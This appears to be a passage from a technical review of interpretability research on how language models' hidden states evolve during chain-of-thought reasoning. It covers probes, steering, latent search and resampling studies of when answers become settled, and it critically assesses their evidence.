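To correct for this, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens, separately for each model and layer, and subtracted the prediction from the measured directness. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness changed from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems had seemed to produce more wandering trajectories, but after the correction they produced straighter ones. In the matched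 models, the corrected correlation was close to zero. The difference between the two groups was much smaller in mathematics and almost absent in satisfiability.

The correction also weakened the correlation between problem difficulty and estimated dimension. On raw data from the reasoning models, harder programming problems had higher-dimensional trajectories when dimension was measured by the number of components needed to hold 90% of the variance (a correlation of +0.65), but lower-dimensional ones when it was estimated from each state's two nearest neighbours (−0.41). After the correction, the correlations were +0.18 and +0.03.

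How well the correction works depends on the fitted line. When Gjølbye and colleagues instead compared problems whose chains had similar lengths, the gap between reasoning models and the others on programming problems remained, but the models ranked quite differently by directness correlation than they had under the correction (the two sets of results had a rank correlation of −0.62). Comparing runs of equal length is safer than relying on a formula to remove the effect of length afterwards.

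### A cluster for each step

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters in the internal states of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version trained on chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each version answered school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset under a prompt that made it begin every step with the word "Step". They recorded the state at the token just before each "Step" and just before the final-answer marker. Then they trained linear probes to distinguish each step's states from those of all other steps.

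The probe for step 1 was over 99% accurate in every layer of every model, and the probe for step 2 reached that level by layer 2. Later steps took more layers to separate. For step 5, accuracy started between 58% and 77%, depending on the model, and passed 90% only after layer 6. Probes trained on one of the three models also worked on the others, with accuracy above 90% at the best layer for nearly all pairs.

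These clusters belong to stages of reasoning, since states from thousands of different questions fall into the same clusters. Probes trained on GSM8K were at least 85% accurate on every step of harder maths problems and of MMLU questions. When Sun and colleagues changed the instructions to ask for step-by-step thinking without prescribing a format, accuracy still ranged from 83% to 93% across steps, although 35.5% of the answers no longer used the "Step" format. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 59%. That comparison doesn't rule out that the probes partly detect how much text the model has written, because later steps come later in the text.

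A linear probe can identify the reasoning step even if that step's states don't form a compact cluster. It needs only a flat boundary with most of the step's states on one side, and each side extends without limit. The prompt could determine the state's position in all the directions the probe doesn't use. So these results show that reasoning passes through recognisable stages, but not how far apart two prompts put the model within a stage.

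Sun and colleagues also used the shared path to steer the model. They averaged the states of correct solutions at each step and pushed the states of new runs back towards that average whenever they moved too far from it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but barely changed on shorter ones. The average came from many different questions, so part of what helps a long solution succeed is evidently common to them.

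### Regimes with their own rules

A regime is a rule for how the state moves, so it can cover states that are far apart. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Carson and Reisizadeh recorded final-layer states at the ends of sentences in eight models, which gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 transitions between consecutive sentences. Forty principal components explained only about half of the variance. Carson and Reisizadeh chose 40 to make the modelling practical, and note that the process isn't necessarily confined to those dimensions.

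This result and Ma and colleagues' figure of fewer than ten dimensions come from methods that measure different things. A tangled thread has one dimension if one counts neighbours along it, but describing the space it fills takes three coordinates. Carson and Reisizadeh also pooled trajectories from many questions, and these spread over more directions than a single chain does.

A single linear rule that predicts each state from the previous one accounted for about 51% of the variance. Four linear rules, with a hidden variable that switches between them, accounted for about 68% on new trajectories. In a separate test that restricted both approaches to the same 40 dimensions, the single rule accounted for 58% and the four rules for 74%.

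Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, used a similar model to compare base models with versions trained for reasoning. If $z_t$ is a compressed version of the state at the end of sentence $t$ and $m_t$ is the regime at that point, the model is

$$P(m_{t+1}=j\mid m_t=i)=Q_{ij},\qquad z_{t+1}=A_{m_t}z_t+b_{m_t}+\varepsilon_t$$

Each regime has its own matrix $A$ and offset $b$, the matrix $Q$ gives the probability of moving from one regime to another, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. An algorithm finds the regimes that best fit the recorded states, without labels from the researchers. The table shows averages over four datasets. The effective number of regimes uses the same formula as the effective number of strategies, so it is low if a few regimes account for most sentences.

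| Model pair | Effective number of regimes: base | Reasoning | Chance of staying in the regime: base | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 | 4.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 | 5.30 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 | 5.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 and QwQ 32B | 5.25 | 5.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

A reasoning model doesn't stay in one regime. The probability of staying in the same regime from one sentence to the next is between 0.77 and 0.82, so a regime lasts four to six sentences on average, and a chain of 100 sentences changes regime about 20 times. The regimes roughly match stages of reasoning that another language model labelled in the text, so a model could pass through all of them while keeping the same wrong strategy.

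When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences, the regimes became much less persistent and predicted the next state worse than a single linear rule did. The rules were also fairly stable across datasets, which suggests that they depend more on the model than on the prompt. It's less clear that the regimes are separate, because several linear rules can approximate one curved rule, much as short straight lines approximate a circle. A better fit therefore doesn't prove that the model switches between distinct modes.

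The input can affect which regime a run enters. Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into dialogues with two models and fitted three regimes to the results. The insertions made a move into the regime of accepting the false claim much more likely, and the fitted rule there pulled states further towards acceptance. (Whether a model returns to such a regime after a disturbance is a question about basins, which needs different experiments.)

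### Where right and wrong solutions separate

Sun and colleagues found that correct and incorrect solutions differ mainly at the end. If the prompt sent some runs into a bad region from the start, the solutions should differ early. In the instruction-trained Llama, the average distance between the states before steps 1 and 2 was 170.1 for correct solutions and 169.8 for incorrect ones. Between the last two steps, it was 79.9 for correct solutions and 75.7 for incorrect ones, and between the last step and the answer marker, it was 115.0 and 101.6.

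Equal distances don't prove that the early paths were the same, since two runs can travel equally far in different directions. The probes are better evidence. Sun and colleagues scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUC rose from 0.61–0.63 on early steps to 0.83 on late steps, with a peak of 0.87. Balancing the number of steps hardly weakened the late signal, so it didn't just reflect solution length. It transferred poorly, though, with an AUC of 0.73 on harder maths problems and 0.60 on GSM8K without the prescribed format.

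*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model's hidden state moved further from one token to the next in correct runs than in incorrect ones, mostly near the end of generation and in the higher layers. This difference was much weaker in a Llama model without reasoning training. A score combining these movements still predicted correctness among runs of similar length.

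Much of this evidence may reflect differences between questions rather than between runs on the same question. Sun and colleagues generated text deterministically, so they had only one solution per question. A probe could therefore do well by detecting which questions are hard. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, tested for this by sampling 32 runs per question from four models. Averaged over the models, correctness probes had an AUC of 0.68 across different GSM8K questions but only 0.55 between runs on the same question. The AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51 on a set of harder maths problems, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a logic task. The exception was a reasoning-trained Llama, whose AUC on GSM8K barely changed.

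He and colleagues also object to matching runs by step number, because step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another. They instead match runs by the proportion of steps completed, and report that probes trained on right and wrong runs of the same question then rank such runs better. So the states carry some information about the run itself. But their first result still makes it hard to treat a high AUC as showing where a solution goes wrong, and it suggests that part of the signal comes from information about the question that was already available in the prompt.

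Harrasse and colleagues found some evidence that repeated runs on the same question differ early on. They generated four beginnings for each question, kept the one that scored best under their fitted regimes, and completed it along with some fresh attempts. The final answers beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 settings, by an average of 4.5 percentage points over all 12. But the procedure also used a scoring rule to choose the final answer, so the early states may not account for all of the gain.

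### The comparison that would decide it

To test whether the prompt fixes the region, one needs several runs from each of several wordings of the same problem. Stop all runs after the same number of tokens, and average the states over a window of perhaps 100 tokens so that the latest word doesn't dominate. Let $W$ be the average squared distance between runs from the same wording, and $B$ the average squared distance between runs from different wordings. If $\mu_p$ is the average state of the runs from wording $p$, then

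$$B - W = \text{average of } \lVert\mu_p-\mu_q\rVert^2 \text{ over pairs of wordings}$$

The share $(B-W)/B$ is the part of the squared distance that comes from the wording. If $W$ is 200 and $B$ is 210, the share is about 5%, and runs from one prompt are nearly as far apart as runs from different prompts. If $W$ is 20 and $B$ is 210, the share is about 90%. What matters most is how the share changes as the chains grow. If it falls towards zero, that would mean reasoning does not stay near its starting point, while a share that stays high would support confinement.

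The lengths have to match because longer runs usually travel further. If one wording made the model write twice as much, $B$ could grow even though the region was the same. At the same token count, however, one run may be finishing while another is still setting up, so it makes sense to also compare runs at equal proportions of the solution, as He and colleagues do.

Even a high share wouldn't show that the prompt confines the search, since the trace a prompt leaves in the states may not affect the reasoning. It helps to measure how far apart the states are in runs that start from the same prompt but solve the problem by different methods. If rewording the prompt moves the states much less than a change of method does, the prompt has left a trace but probably hasn't confined the search.

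None of the experiments described above makes the full comparison. Sun and colleagues did part of it by giving the same questions with and without a prescribed format. The average cosine similarity between the resulting states was about 0.41, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Because each prompt had only one deterministic run, there is no $W$ to compare with this apparently large shift. The experiment by He and colleagues has repeated runs but no reworded questions. The public archive of trajectories from Gjølbye and colleagues has five runs per problem, and 30 for one model, so it could supply $W$ at any chosen length. New runs on reworded versions of the same problems would supply $B$.

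## What the prompt settles before the reasoning begins

A chain of thought can pass through many different states and still end at an answer that the prompt had already settled. Researchers have looked for such answers in the activations at the end of the prompt and have found them on some tasks. Three claims about these activations need separate evidence: that a probe can predict the final answer from them, that they cause the answer, and that the reasoning can't overturn it. Activations can predict an answer without causing it, and they can influence an answer without fixing it.

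### Predicting the answer

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. All five had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered two-choice questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, or whether a statement fits a described order of three objects. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at the final colon, before the model had written anything.

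Their probe is a difference of means. They averaged the recorded states over the questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted. A new question with state $x$ then gets a score $s$ from the angle between its state and that difference:

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}},\qquad s=\cos(x,w)$$

The researchers built the probe on 500 questions per task and tested it on another 500. The table averages the results over the five models. Its last two columns come from a separate test, in which the researchers tampered with the chain of thought.

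| Task | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with it | Probe AUC | Answers changed when the chain was removed | Answers changed when a wrong chain replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 86% | 86% | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 72% | 82% | 0.91 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.75 | 6% | 32% |

An AUC of 0.996 is stronger evidence than it may look. The models sampled their replies at temperature 0.7, but the state at the colon is the same in every run on a question, so the probe can't tell one run from another. Suppose half the questions usually lead to "yes" and half to "no", and each leads to its usual answer with probability $q$. A "yes" run then outscores a "no" run with probability $q^2$ and ties with probability $2q(1-q)$. Counting ties as half, even a perfect probe has an AUC of

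$$q^2+q(1-q)=q$$

If the usual answer came up only 90% of the time, no probe could score above 0.90. So chance during the reasoning must hardly ever have affected the answer on the first two tasks.

The probe also seems to track the model's own answer rather than the correct one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right with a chain of thought, yet its probe had an AUC of 0.988. A probe that tracked the correct answer would have done much worse, unless many of the model's errors were replies without a readable answer.

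It's less clear that the probe detects a decision. If a model says "no anachronism" whenever it is unsure, a probe that detects difficulty will predict its answers. Or the probe may detect that the sentence puts a modern object in an old setting, from which the answer follows immediately. Cox and colleagues accept a similar interpretation. When they converted the probe's direction into vocabulary scores, the top tokens tended to be general concepts such as "impossible" instead of answer labels. They still call such a concept, when active, a pre-committed answer, because an observer could infer the answer from it. That use of the term seems reasonable for the iPhone sentence, but it wouldn't be for a long calculation.

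Logical deduction is the task most like a calculation, and its AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Cox and colleagues conclude that on this task the models compute the answer during the chain of thought. Probes tend to do worse on tasks where chain of thought helps more, but the pattern is loose. Chain of thought helped about as much on sports questions as on logical deduction, yet the probes did far better on sports questions. Among the five models, Gemma 2 9B gained the most on logical deduction (from 65% to 90%) and also had the highest AUC there. A low AUC also doesn't prove that the answer was still undecided, because a linear probe at one position can miss information that the model holds elsewhere or in another form.

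The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B and got considerably lower AUCs on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC stayed above 0.9. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studied a different outcome, whether a reasoning model decides to call an external tool. Before the first reasoning token, linear probes detected this decision over 90% of the time in all four model-benchmark pairs, and over 95% of the time in three of them. The two results are compatible if it is usually clear from a request whether it needs a tool. The tool-call probes became significantly less accurate during the reasoning, which could mean that the reasoning reopened the decision, or only that the model represented it differently by then.

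### Causing the answer

To test for causation, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the residual stream in one layer while the model wrote its reply:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t+\alpha w \quad\text{at every generated token } t$$

On questions the model had answered correctly, they pushed it towards the other answer, with $|\alpha|$ up to 20. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length orthogonal to $w$.

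The flip rate depends on the strength of the push, the model and the task. In the five instruction-trained models, pushing along the probe's direction always flipped more answers than pushing along random directions. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mostly because random pushes affected them less. In general, random pushes flipped at most about half of the answers, which is what guessing between two options would produce. At high strengths, more and more replies contained no readable answer.

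Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then judged the flipped replies. Some contained a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others contained correct reasoning but a conclusion that contradicted it. One stated that limes are the cheapest fruit on the stand and concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. In a random sample of 200 flipped replies, 47 argued validly from a false premise, 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both faults. GPT-5-mini labelled the remaining 5 as sound, which must be a mistake, since every answer in the sample was wrong. When it judged the same 200 again, 81.5% of the labels matched the first set.

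Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show intact reasoning, because the model had to pick a falsehood that fitted its conclusion. This is plausible for the Messi reply and others like it, but over half the sample had both faults, so the steering probably also did a good deal of general damage.

A bigger problem for the causal claim is that the edit acted on every generated token, including the one that states the answer. It could therefore have changed that token directly, whatever the model's state was at the colon. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim to have found a direction that is present before the reasoning and affects the answer, but leave open whether the edit changed an early commitment. A closer test would edit only the activations at the colon and then let the model write undisturbed. If the answer flipped, that would show that the state at the colon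 matters, but an unchanged answer would not rule this out, because the model might have recovered the answer from the question itself, to which every later token can attend.

For GPT-OSS 20B, steering along the probe's direction worked hardly better than steering in random directions, even on the anachronism task, where the probe predicted the answer well. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models' answers depend more on the text the models write, but concede that their kind of steering may not work on such models. *Therefore I am. I Think* reports that steering with vectors from the activations before generation affected both the chain of thought and the tool decision.

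### Overturning the answer

The last two columns of the table show how Cox and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies. In one version, they replaced the chain of thought with "..." and asked for the answer immediately. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the chain so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

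Removing the chain of thought changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues take this as direct evidence that most answers are in place before the reasoning. The result supports them, but less strongly than it appears to, because a pure guess between two options matches the original answer half the time. If 20% of the answers changed, up to 40% may have been undecided before the reasoning.

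Wrong chains had a much larger effect. Probes were nearly perfect on two tasks, anachronisms and social acceptability, but wrong chains overturned 52% to 78% of the answers on anachronisms, depending on the model, and only 10% to 38% on social acceptability. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a wrong chain will overturn the early answer, which Cox and colleagues describe as "held defeasibly".

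But the models didn't write those wrong chains themselves, and might almost never do so. Judging by the AUCs on anachronisms and social acceptability, the models' own reasoning almost never ended in a different answer from the one the probe predicted.

This still isn't evidence of a trap, because most of these early answers were right. A good model may have 29 ready at the end of the pens question, write out the multiplication and the subtraction, and arrive at 29. There was nothing to overturn. Where there was something to work out, the reasoning made a difference. The improvement of Gemma 2 9B on logical deduction from 65% to 90% means that at least 24 questions in every 100 went from wrong to right. (The prompts for the two conditions differed slightly, since only one set of worked examples included reasoning.)

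An experiment on confinement would need many sampled chains for each question on which the probe predicts a wrong answer. If the model often solved other questions of the same kind but almost never these, its early state would be a plausible cause. A high AUC averaged over mostly easy questions can't show this. Repeated runs are important because He and colleagues found a difference between probes that compare questions and probes that compare runs on one question.

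### Searching for a better state

Another way to find out how much the prompt settles is to keep the question as it is and alter activations until the answer changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, introduced a method of this kind called LatentSeek. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question once with greedy decoding. The method stores the final-layer state $h_t$ behind each token $y_t$ in the opening part of the reply, for instance the first 20%. These states are the starting latents.
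2. The same model grades its own answer, which gives a reward $R$ between −1 and 0. If the reward is high enough, the search stops.
3. Otherwise, a policy-gradient update changes the latents. Policy gradients are a standard tool of reinforcement learning that adjusts the probability of a choice in proportion to its reward.
4. Software converts every latent into its most likely token. The model continues from this new opening with greedy decoding, and the search goes back to step 2, typically for at most ten rounds.

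If $u_v$ is the output vector of token $v$ and $\eta$ is the step size, the update in its plain form is

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t+\eta R\Big(u_{y_t}-\sum_v P(v\mid h_t)\,u_v\Big)$$

The term in brackets points towards the token the latent last produced. Because $R$ is never positive, the update moves the latent away from that token and towards the alternatives. A poor grade makes the old opening less likely but contains no information about what a good one would be.

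Step 4 matters for reach because it turns the latents back into tokens before the model continues, so the model finishes its reply from a state that a text produces. That text can be very strange. One reply began "Let find this, let'll more understand it down step two" and still reached the correct answer of 230 miles, whereas the ordinary chain of thought had ended at 197.5. Sampling would almost never produce that opening, although it might well lead to 230 by a more normal route.

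Across six models and two answer formats, LatentSeek raised accuracy by an average of 10.75 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.93 on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the average gain was one or two problems. The GSM8K figure depends heavily on weak baselines. In one of the formats, Li and colleagues measured 50.2% for Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary chain of thought and 78.5% with LatentSeek. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.7% and 82.6% for the same model and methods. Across its five models, LatentSeek's gain was below one point on GSM8K and between two and three on MATH-500.

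Li and colleagues also tried two forms of search without guidance. In one, they added random noise once to the starting latents. In the other, they kept the updates but replaced the grades with a constant reward of −1. Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as with ordinary chain of thought in both cases, and they conclude that the gains come from the guidance. But both controls also removed the step that stops the search when the grader accepts an answer. LatentSeek gets several attempts and a grader that is right about 83% of the time, while the random-noise control gets one attempt and no grader.

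Li and colleagues' test with a perfect grader suggests that the extra attempts matter a lot. The grader compared each answer with the true one and gave 0 for a match and −1 for anything else. Every failure earned the same reward, so they describe the search as close to blind exploration. Yet accuracy across five models rose from 80.2% with self-grading to 90.2% with the perfect grader on GSM8K, and from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500. With up to 256 rounds, a model of 1.5 billion parameters went from 54.8% to 82.8% on MATH-500. Because the search stops at the true answer, these percentages measure coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, and not the accuracy a user would see. They show that small models can reach a correct answer to many problems within a few dozen altered openings of the same prompt. Plain sampling with the same stopping rule might solve as many.

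### Random edits

The GradCuit method of Yu and colleagues edits the model's internal states directly. It appends "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step." to the prompt, runs the text through the first half of the layers, and adds an adjustable offset to the states of that sentence. The later layers then process the altered states, and every token of the reply can attend to them. Given the result of Mishra and colleagues on steering, probably no prompt would produce these states.

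The model generates its reply with greedy decoding and judges its own final answer, giving a reward of 0 if it accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it. After a rejection, GradCuit changes the offset to make the rejected reply less likely, and the model generates a new one. This repeats until the model accepts an answer or GradCuit has made ten updates.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B changed its method without any rewording of the prompt. The problem is to find the largest profit a merchant can make by buying either $5,000 of jewellery that will gain 2.5% or $8,000 of electronics that will gain 1.2%. The model first chose the electronics, with a profit of $96. After the search, it compared the two profits and gave the correct answer, $125.

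Yu and colleagues also replaced the guided updates with random ones. The result is easy to misreport. Random GradCuit reached 60.6% on average over three models and three benchmarks, which is about the same as the 60.3% of LatentSeek, a different method with guidance. It did not match guided GradCuit, which reached about 64% on the same tests. Over all five models, the averages build up like this:

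| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 60.5% |
| With the added sentence | 62.0% |
| With random edits and self-grading | 64.2% |
| With guided edits and self-grading | 66.6% |

Guided edits beat random edits in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other, so the gap is probably real even though each result comes from a single run. But the guided steps also appear to have been much larger. By the paper's description, a random step had a total length of 0.001. In Llama 3.2 3B, that length is spread over about 40,000 numbers, so each changed by roughly 0.000005. The first guided step would have changed each number by about 0.001, making it about 200 times as long. Yu and colleagues state that they didn't match the lengths, so some of the benefit they attribute to guidance could come from larger steps.

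The random steps were so small that they should have had very little effect. The model stored its activations to two or three significant digits, so rounding would erase a change of 0.000005 in any number that wasn't already close to zero. If the code matches the description, an edit barely above rounding error was often enough to change the reply. This is less surprising given the Thinking Machines experiment, in which rounding differences alone changed the replies.

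Greedy decoding from states extremely close to the prompt's own state can lead to a different answer, sometimes the right one. At least on these questions, the prompt's wording doesn't confine the model to a wide region of states that all lead to the same answer. Noise alone doesn't improve accuracy, as the test by Li and colleagues showed. It produces different replies, and the model's grading of its own replies determines when the search stops. The grading also protects correct answers, because the search disturbs only answers the model has rejected.

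These results don't show that random edits reach anything that sampling can't. The nearest comparison in Yu and colleagues' results is a method that samples five replies at temperature 1 and has the model pick one by grading them itself. This method averaged 61.7%, against 64.2% for random edits. It isn't clear which method generated more replies, because sampling always writes five, while the search with random edits can write up to eleven but stops as soon as the model accepts one (with guided edits, the average was 2.4). The sampling method also omitted the added sentence, and a temperature of 1 can harm small models. The fair control would keep the sentence, leave the activations alone, and resample at a moderate temperature after each rejection.

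These experiments used replies of at most 4,096 tokens. *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) describes a related search run before much longer replies. It places placeholder tokens after the question and adjusts their vectors to make the model's predictions at those positions more confident. Each update adds a random perturbation in proportion to the confidence it produces. Because the confidence score is always positive, every step moves some way in the random direction. The model then writes a single reply. With up to 64,000 tokens per reply, Qwen3 14B went from 75% to 80% on the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. That is three more problems, which is too few to establish that the starting state still matters after such long reasoning.

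Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the best-controlled comparison in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*. They computed a steering vector from the contrast between prompts that ask for detailed reasoning and prompts that ask for a direct answer. For each question, they added this vector to the model's internal states at 20 different strengths and took a majority vote over the replies. The baseline was a majority vote over the same number of replies from the unedited model. Steering raised average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 67.8% to 71.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 52.6% to 56.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

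The equal number of replies matters because extra samples improve majority voting only up to a point. As the sample grows, the vote settles on the most common answer, and if that answer is wrong, more samples from the same starting state won't correct it. Varying the state can change which answer is most common. The resulting gain is fairly good evidence that some wrong answers come from the starting state rather than from a lack of ability, though part of it may come from a few steering strengths that work better than no steering. The vector also came from two ordinary instructions, so a change of wording might have had much the same effect.

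## When a chain of thought commits to an answer

Researchers can find out when an answer is settled without looking inside the model. They stop a chain of thought partway, let the model finish it many times from there, and count the final answers. If nearly all the continuations agree, the prompt and the text so far have settled the answer; otherwise, it is still open. Repeating this at different points along the chain shows when the answer became settled and how much of it the prompt had already decided.

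### Resampling a chain from the middle

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, applied this method to sixteen open models. Each model first answered a question once, at temperature 0.7, which gave the chain to study. The researchers then cut the chain every 16 tokens, starting before the first token, and had the model write 16 independent continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that end in answer $a$ is an estimate of

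$$p_k(a)=P(\text{final answer is }a\mid\text{question and first }k\text{ tokens})$$

The probabilities of all the answers at one cut make up the answer distribution.

This differs from interrupting the model and asking for its answer immediately, as Cox and colleagues did when they replaced the chain of thought with "...". A continuation includes any corrections the model would make later. Halfway through the pens question, a model might give a wrong answer if interrupted but still reach 29 in most continuations.

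The method takes a lot of compute. A chain of 600 tokens has 39 cuts and needs 624 continuations, or roughly 180,000 tokens. Longer chains have more cuts, and continuations from early cuts are nearly as long as the chain itself, so the number of tokens generated grows with the square of the chain's length. A chain of 10,000 tokens, cut at the same intervals, would take about 50 million. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues capped generation at 600 tokens, so their results mostly concern short reasoning.

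### Measuring one trajectory

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, 12 and 18, and a chain with four cuts gives these distributions:

| Position in the chain | Probability of 12 | Probability of 18 | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.84 |
| One third | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.96 |
| Two thirds | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.53 |
| End | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.22 |

Effective support measures how many answers are still plausible. It uses the same formula as the effective number of strategies, with answer probabilities in place of strategy shares. Here it averages 1.64. The most probable answer changes once, from 12 to 18.

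Path length adds up how far the distribution moves between neighbouring cuts:

$$V=\sum_k \tfrac12\sum_a |p_{k+1}(a)-p_k(a)|$$

The three moves are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.10, so the path length is 0.65. The distance from the first distribution to the last is also 0.65, which means the chain never doubled back. Most of the movement happened in the middle third.

The commitment time for a threshold $\tau$ above 0.5 is the first cut from which one answer stays at or above $\tau$ until the end:

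$$k_{\text{commit}}(\tau)=\min\{k:\text{some } a \text{ has } p_j(a)\ge\tau \text{ for all } j\ge k\}$$

The chain commits to 18 at the third distribution, two thirds of the way through, with $\tau=0.8$, but only at the end with $\tau=0.9$. Nobody can know the commitment time until the chain has finished, because a chain that gives an answer a probability of 0.8 still ends on a different answer one time in five.

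Researchers often track only the entropy, the logarithm of the effective support, which doesn't identify the most probable answer. A chain that gives 12 a probability of 0.9 throughout has the same entropy at every cut as a chain that gives 18 a probability of 0.9 throughout. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared chains from different models on the same question and found that chains with closely matching entropy curves could have different most probable answers.

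Estimates from sixteen continuations are also noisy. At a threshold of 0.8, at least 13 continuations must agree. If an answer's true probability is 0.9, fewer than 13 will agree at about 7% of cuts, so about half of all chains will fall below the threshold at least once in ten cuts. Each fall delays the measured commitment. Noise also makes the measured path longer. Even if two answers stay equally likely, the estimates at neighbouring cuts differ by 0.14 on average.

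### Why every clear answer ends in commitment

The probability of an answer now is the average of its probabilities after the next token, weighted by how likely each token is:

$$p_k(a)=\sum_v P(v\mid\text{text so far})\;p_{k+1}(a\mid v)$$

A process with this property is called a martingale. The property holds as long as the chain and its continuations use the same sampling settings. If 70% of fresh attempts at a question end in 12, the average probability of 12 across many chains is still 70% halfway through and at the end, even though it rises towards 1 in some chains and falls in others.

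Every chain of thought that ends in a clear answer has to commit to it at some point, so committing is not in itself evidence that the prompt limits the model's internal states. That evidence has to come from when the chain commits and which answer it commits to.

The same rule affects how to read a theorem in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They define the potential of a partial chain as the probability of reaching the right answer from it. They prove that among chains that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next, and they take this to reflect an accumulation of evidence. But selecting the successful chains is enough to produce the rise. Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the next token is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. Among the chains that end correctly, 80% had the token that raised the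 potential, so their average is now 0.68. The average is 0.32 among chains that end wrongly and still 0.5 over all chains.

### How chains find and lose the right answer

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sort chains by where the right answer led or tied for the lead, and by whether the chain's final answer was right.

| Where the right answer leads | Chain ends correctly | Chain ends wrongly |
|---|---|---|
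| Throughout | Stable success | Stochastic miss |
| At the start and end, with a gap | Detour success | Stochastic miss |
| At the end but not the start | Rescue | Stochastic miss |
| At the start but not the end | Fragile success | Escape |
| Only in between | Fragile success | Failed rescue |
| Nowhere | Fragile success | Never discovered |

If the chain in the example ends in 18, it is a rescue if 18 is right and an escape if 12 is right. If the right answer is 15, it was never discovered.

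An escape is evidence against the prompt being the problem, because the right answer was the most common one among fresh attempts from the prompt alone. A majority vote over enough of these attempts would therefore get the question right. In the other two main classes, never discovered and failed rescue, the vote would fail because a wrong answer was more common from the start.

"Never discovered" looks most like confinement, but the label covers every case in which the right answer never becomes the most likely one. It applies when the right answer stays at 40% and a wrong one stays at 60%, even though five fresh attempts would produce the right answer at least once 92% of the time. It also applies when the right answer has a probability of one in a million. Sixteen continuations can't reliably distinguish a rare answer from an absent one, since an answer with a probability of 5% fails to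 appear in any of them 44% of the time.

The sixteen models had between 1.5 and 34 billion parameters. They answered questions from GSM8K, from SVAMP (another set of arithmetic word problems), from the algebra part of MATH, and from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues give the shares of never-discovered answers and escapes for each model but not overall. The mix differs markedly even between models of similar accuracy, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a model mostly fails to find right answers or mostly finds them and then loses them.

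They suggest that escapes and failed rescues can point to overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model away from the right answer. But by the averaging rule, if the right answer starts with a probability of 70%, then 30% of chains must end in a wrong answer, and nearly all of those will count as escapes even if reasoning does no harm on average. Showing harm would require comparing the final answers with those the model gives when it is made to stop early.

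The token limit may also put some questions in the wrong class. One of the models was a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, which tends to write at length, and replies without a readable answer counted as a separate "null" answer. If many of its continuations hit the limit before answering, the null answer could be the most common one at every point, and the question would count as never discovered.

On every measure, chains from the same model on the same benchmark varied more than the averages across models or benchmarks did. But each model generated only one chain per question, so this variation includes differences between easy and hard questions.

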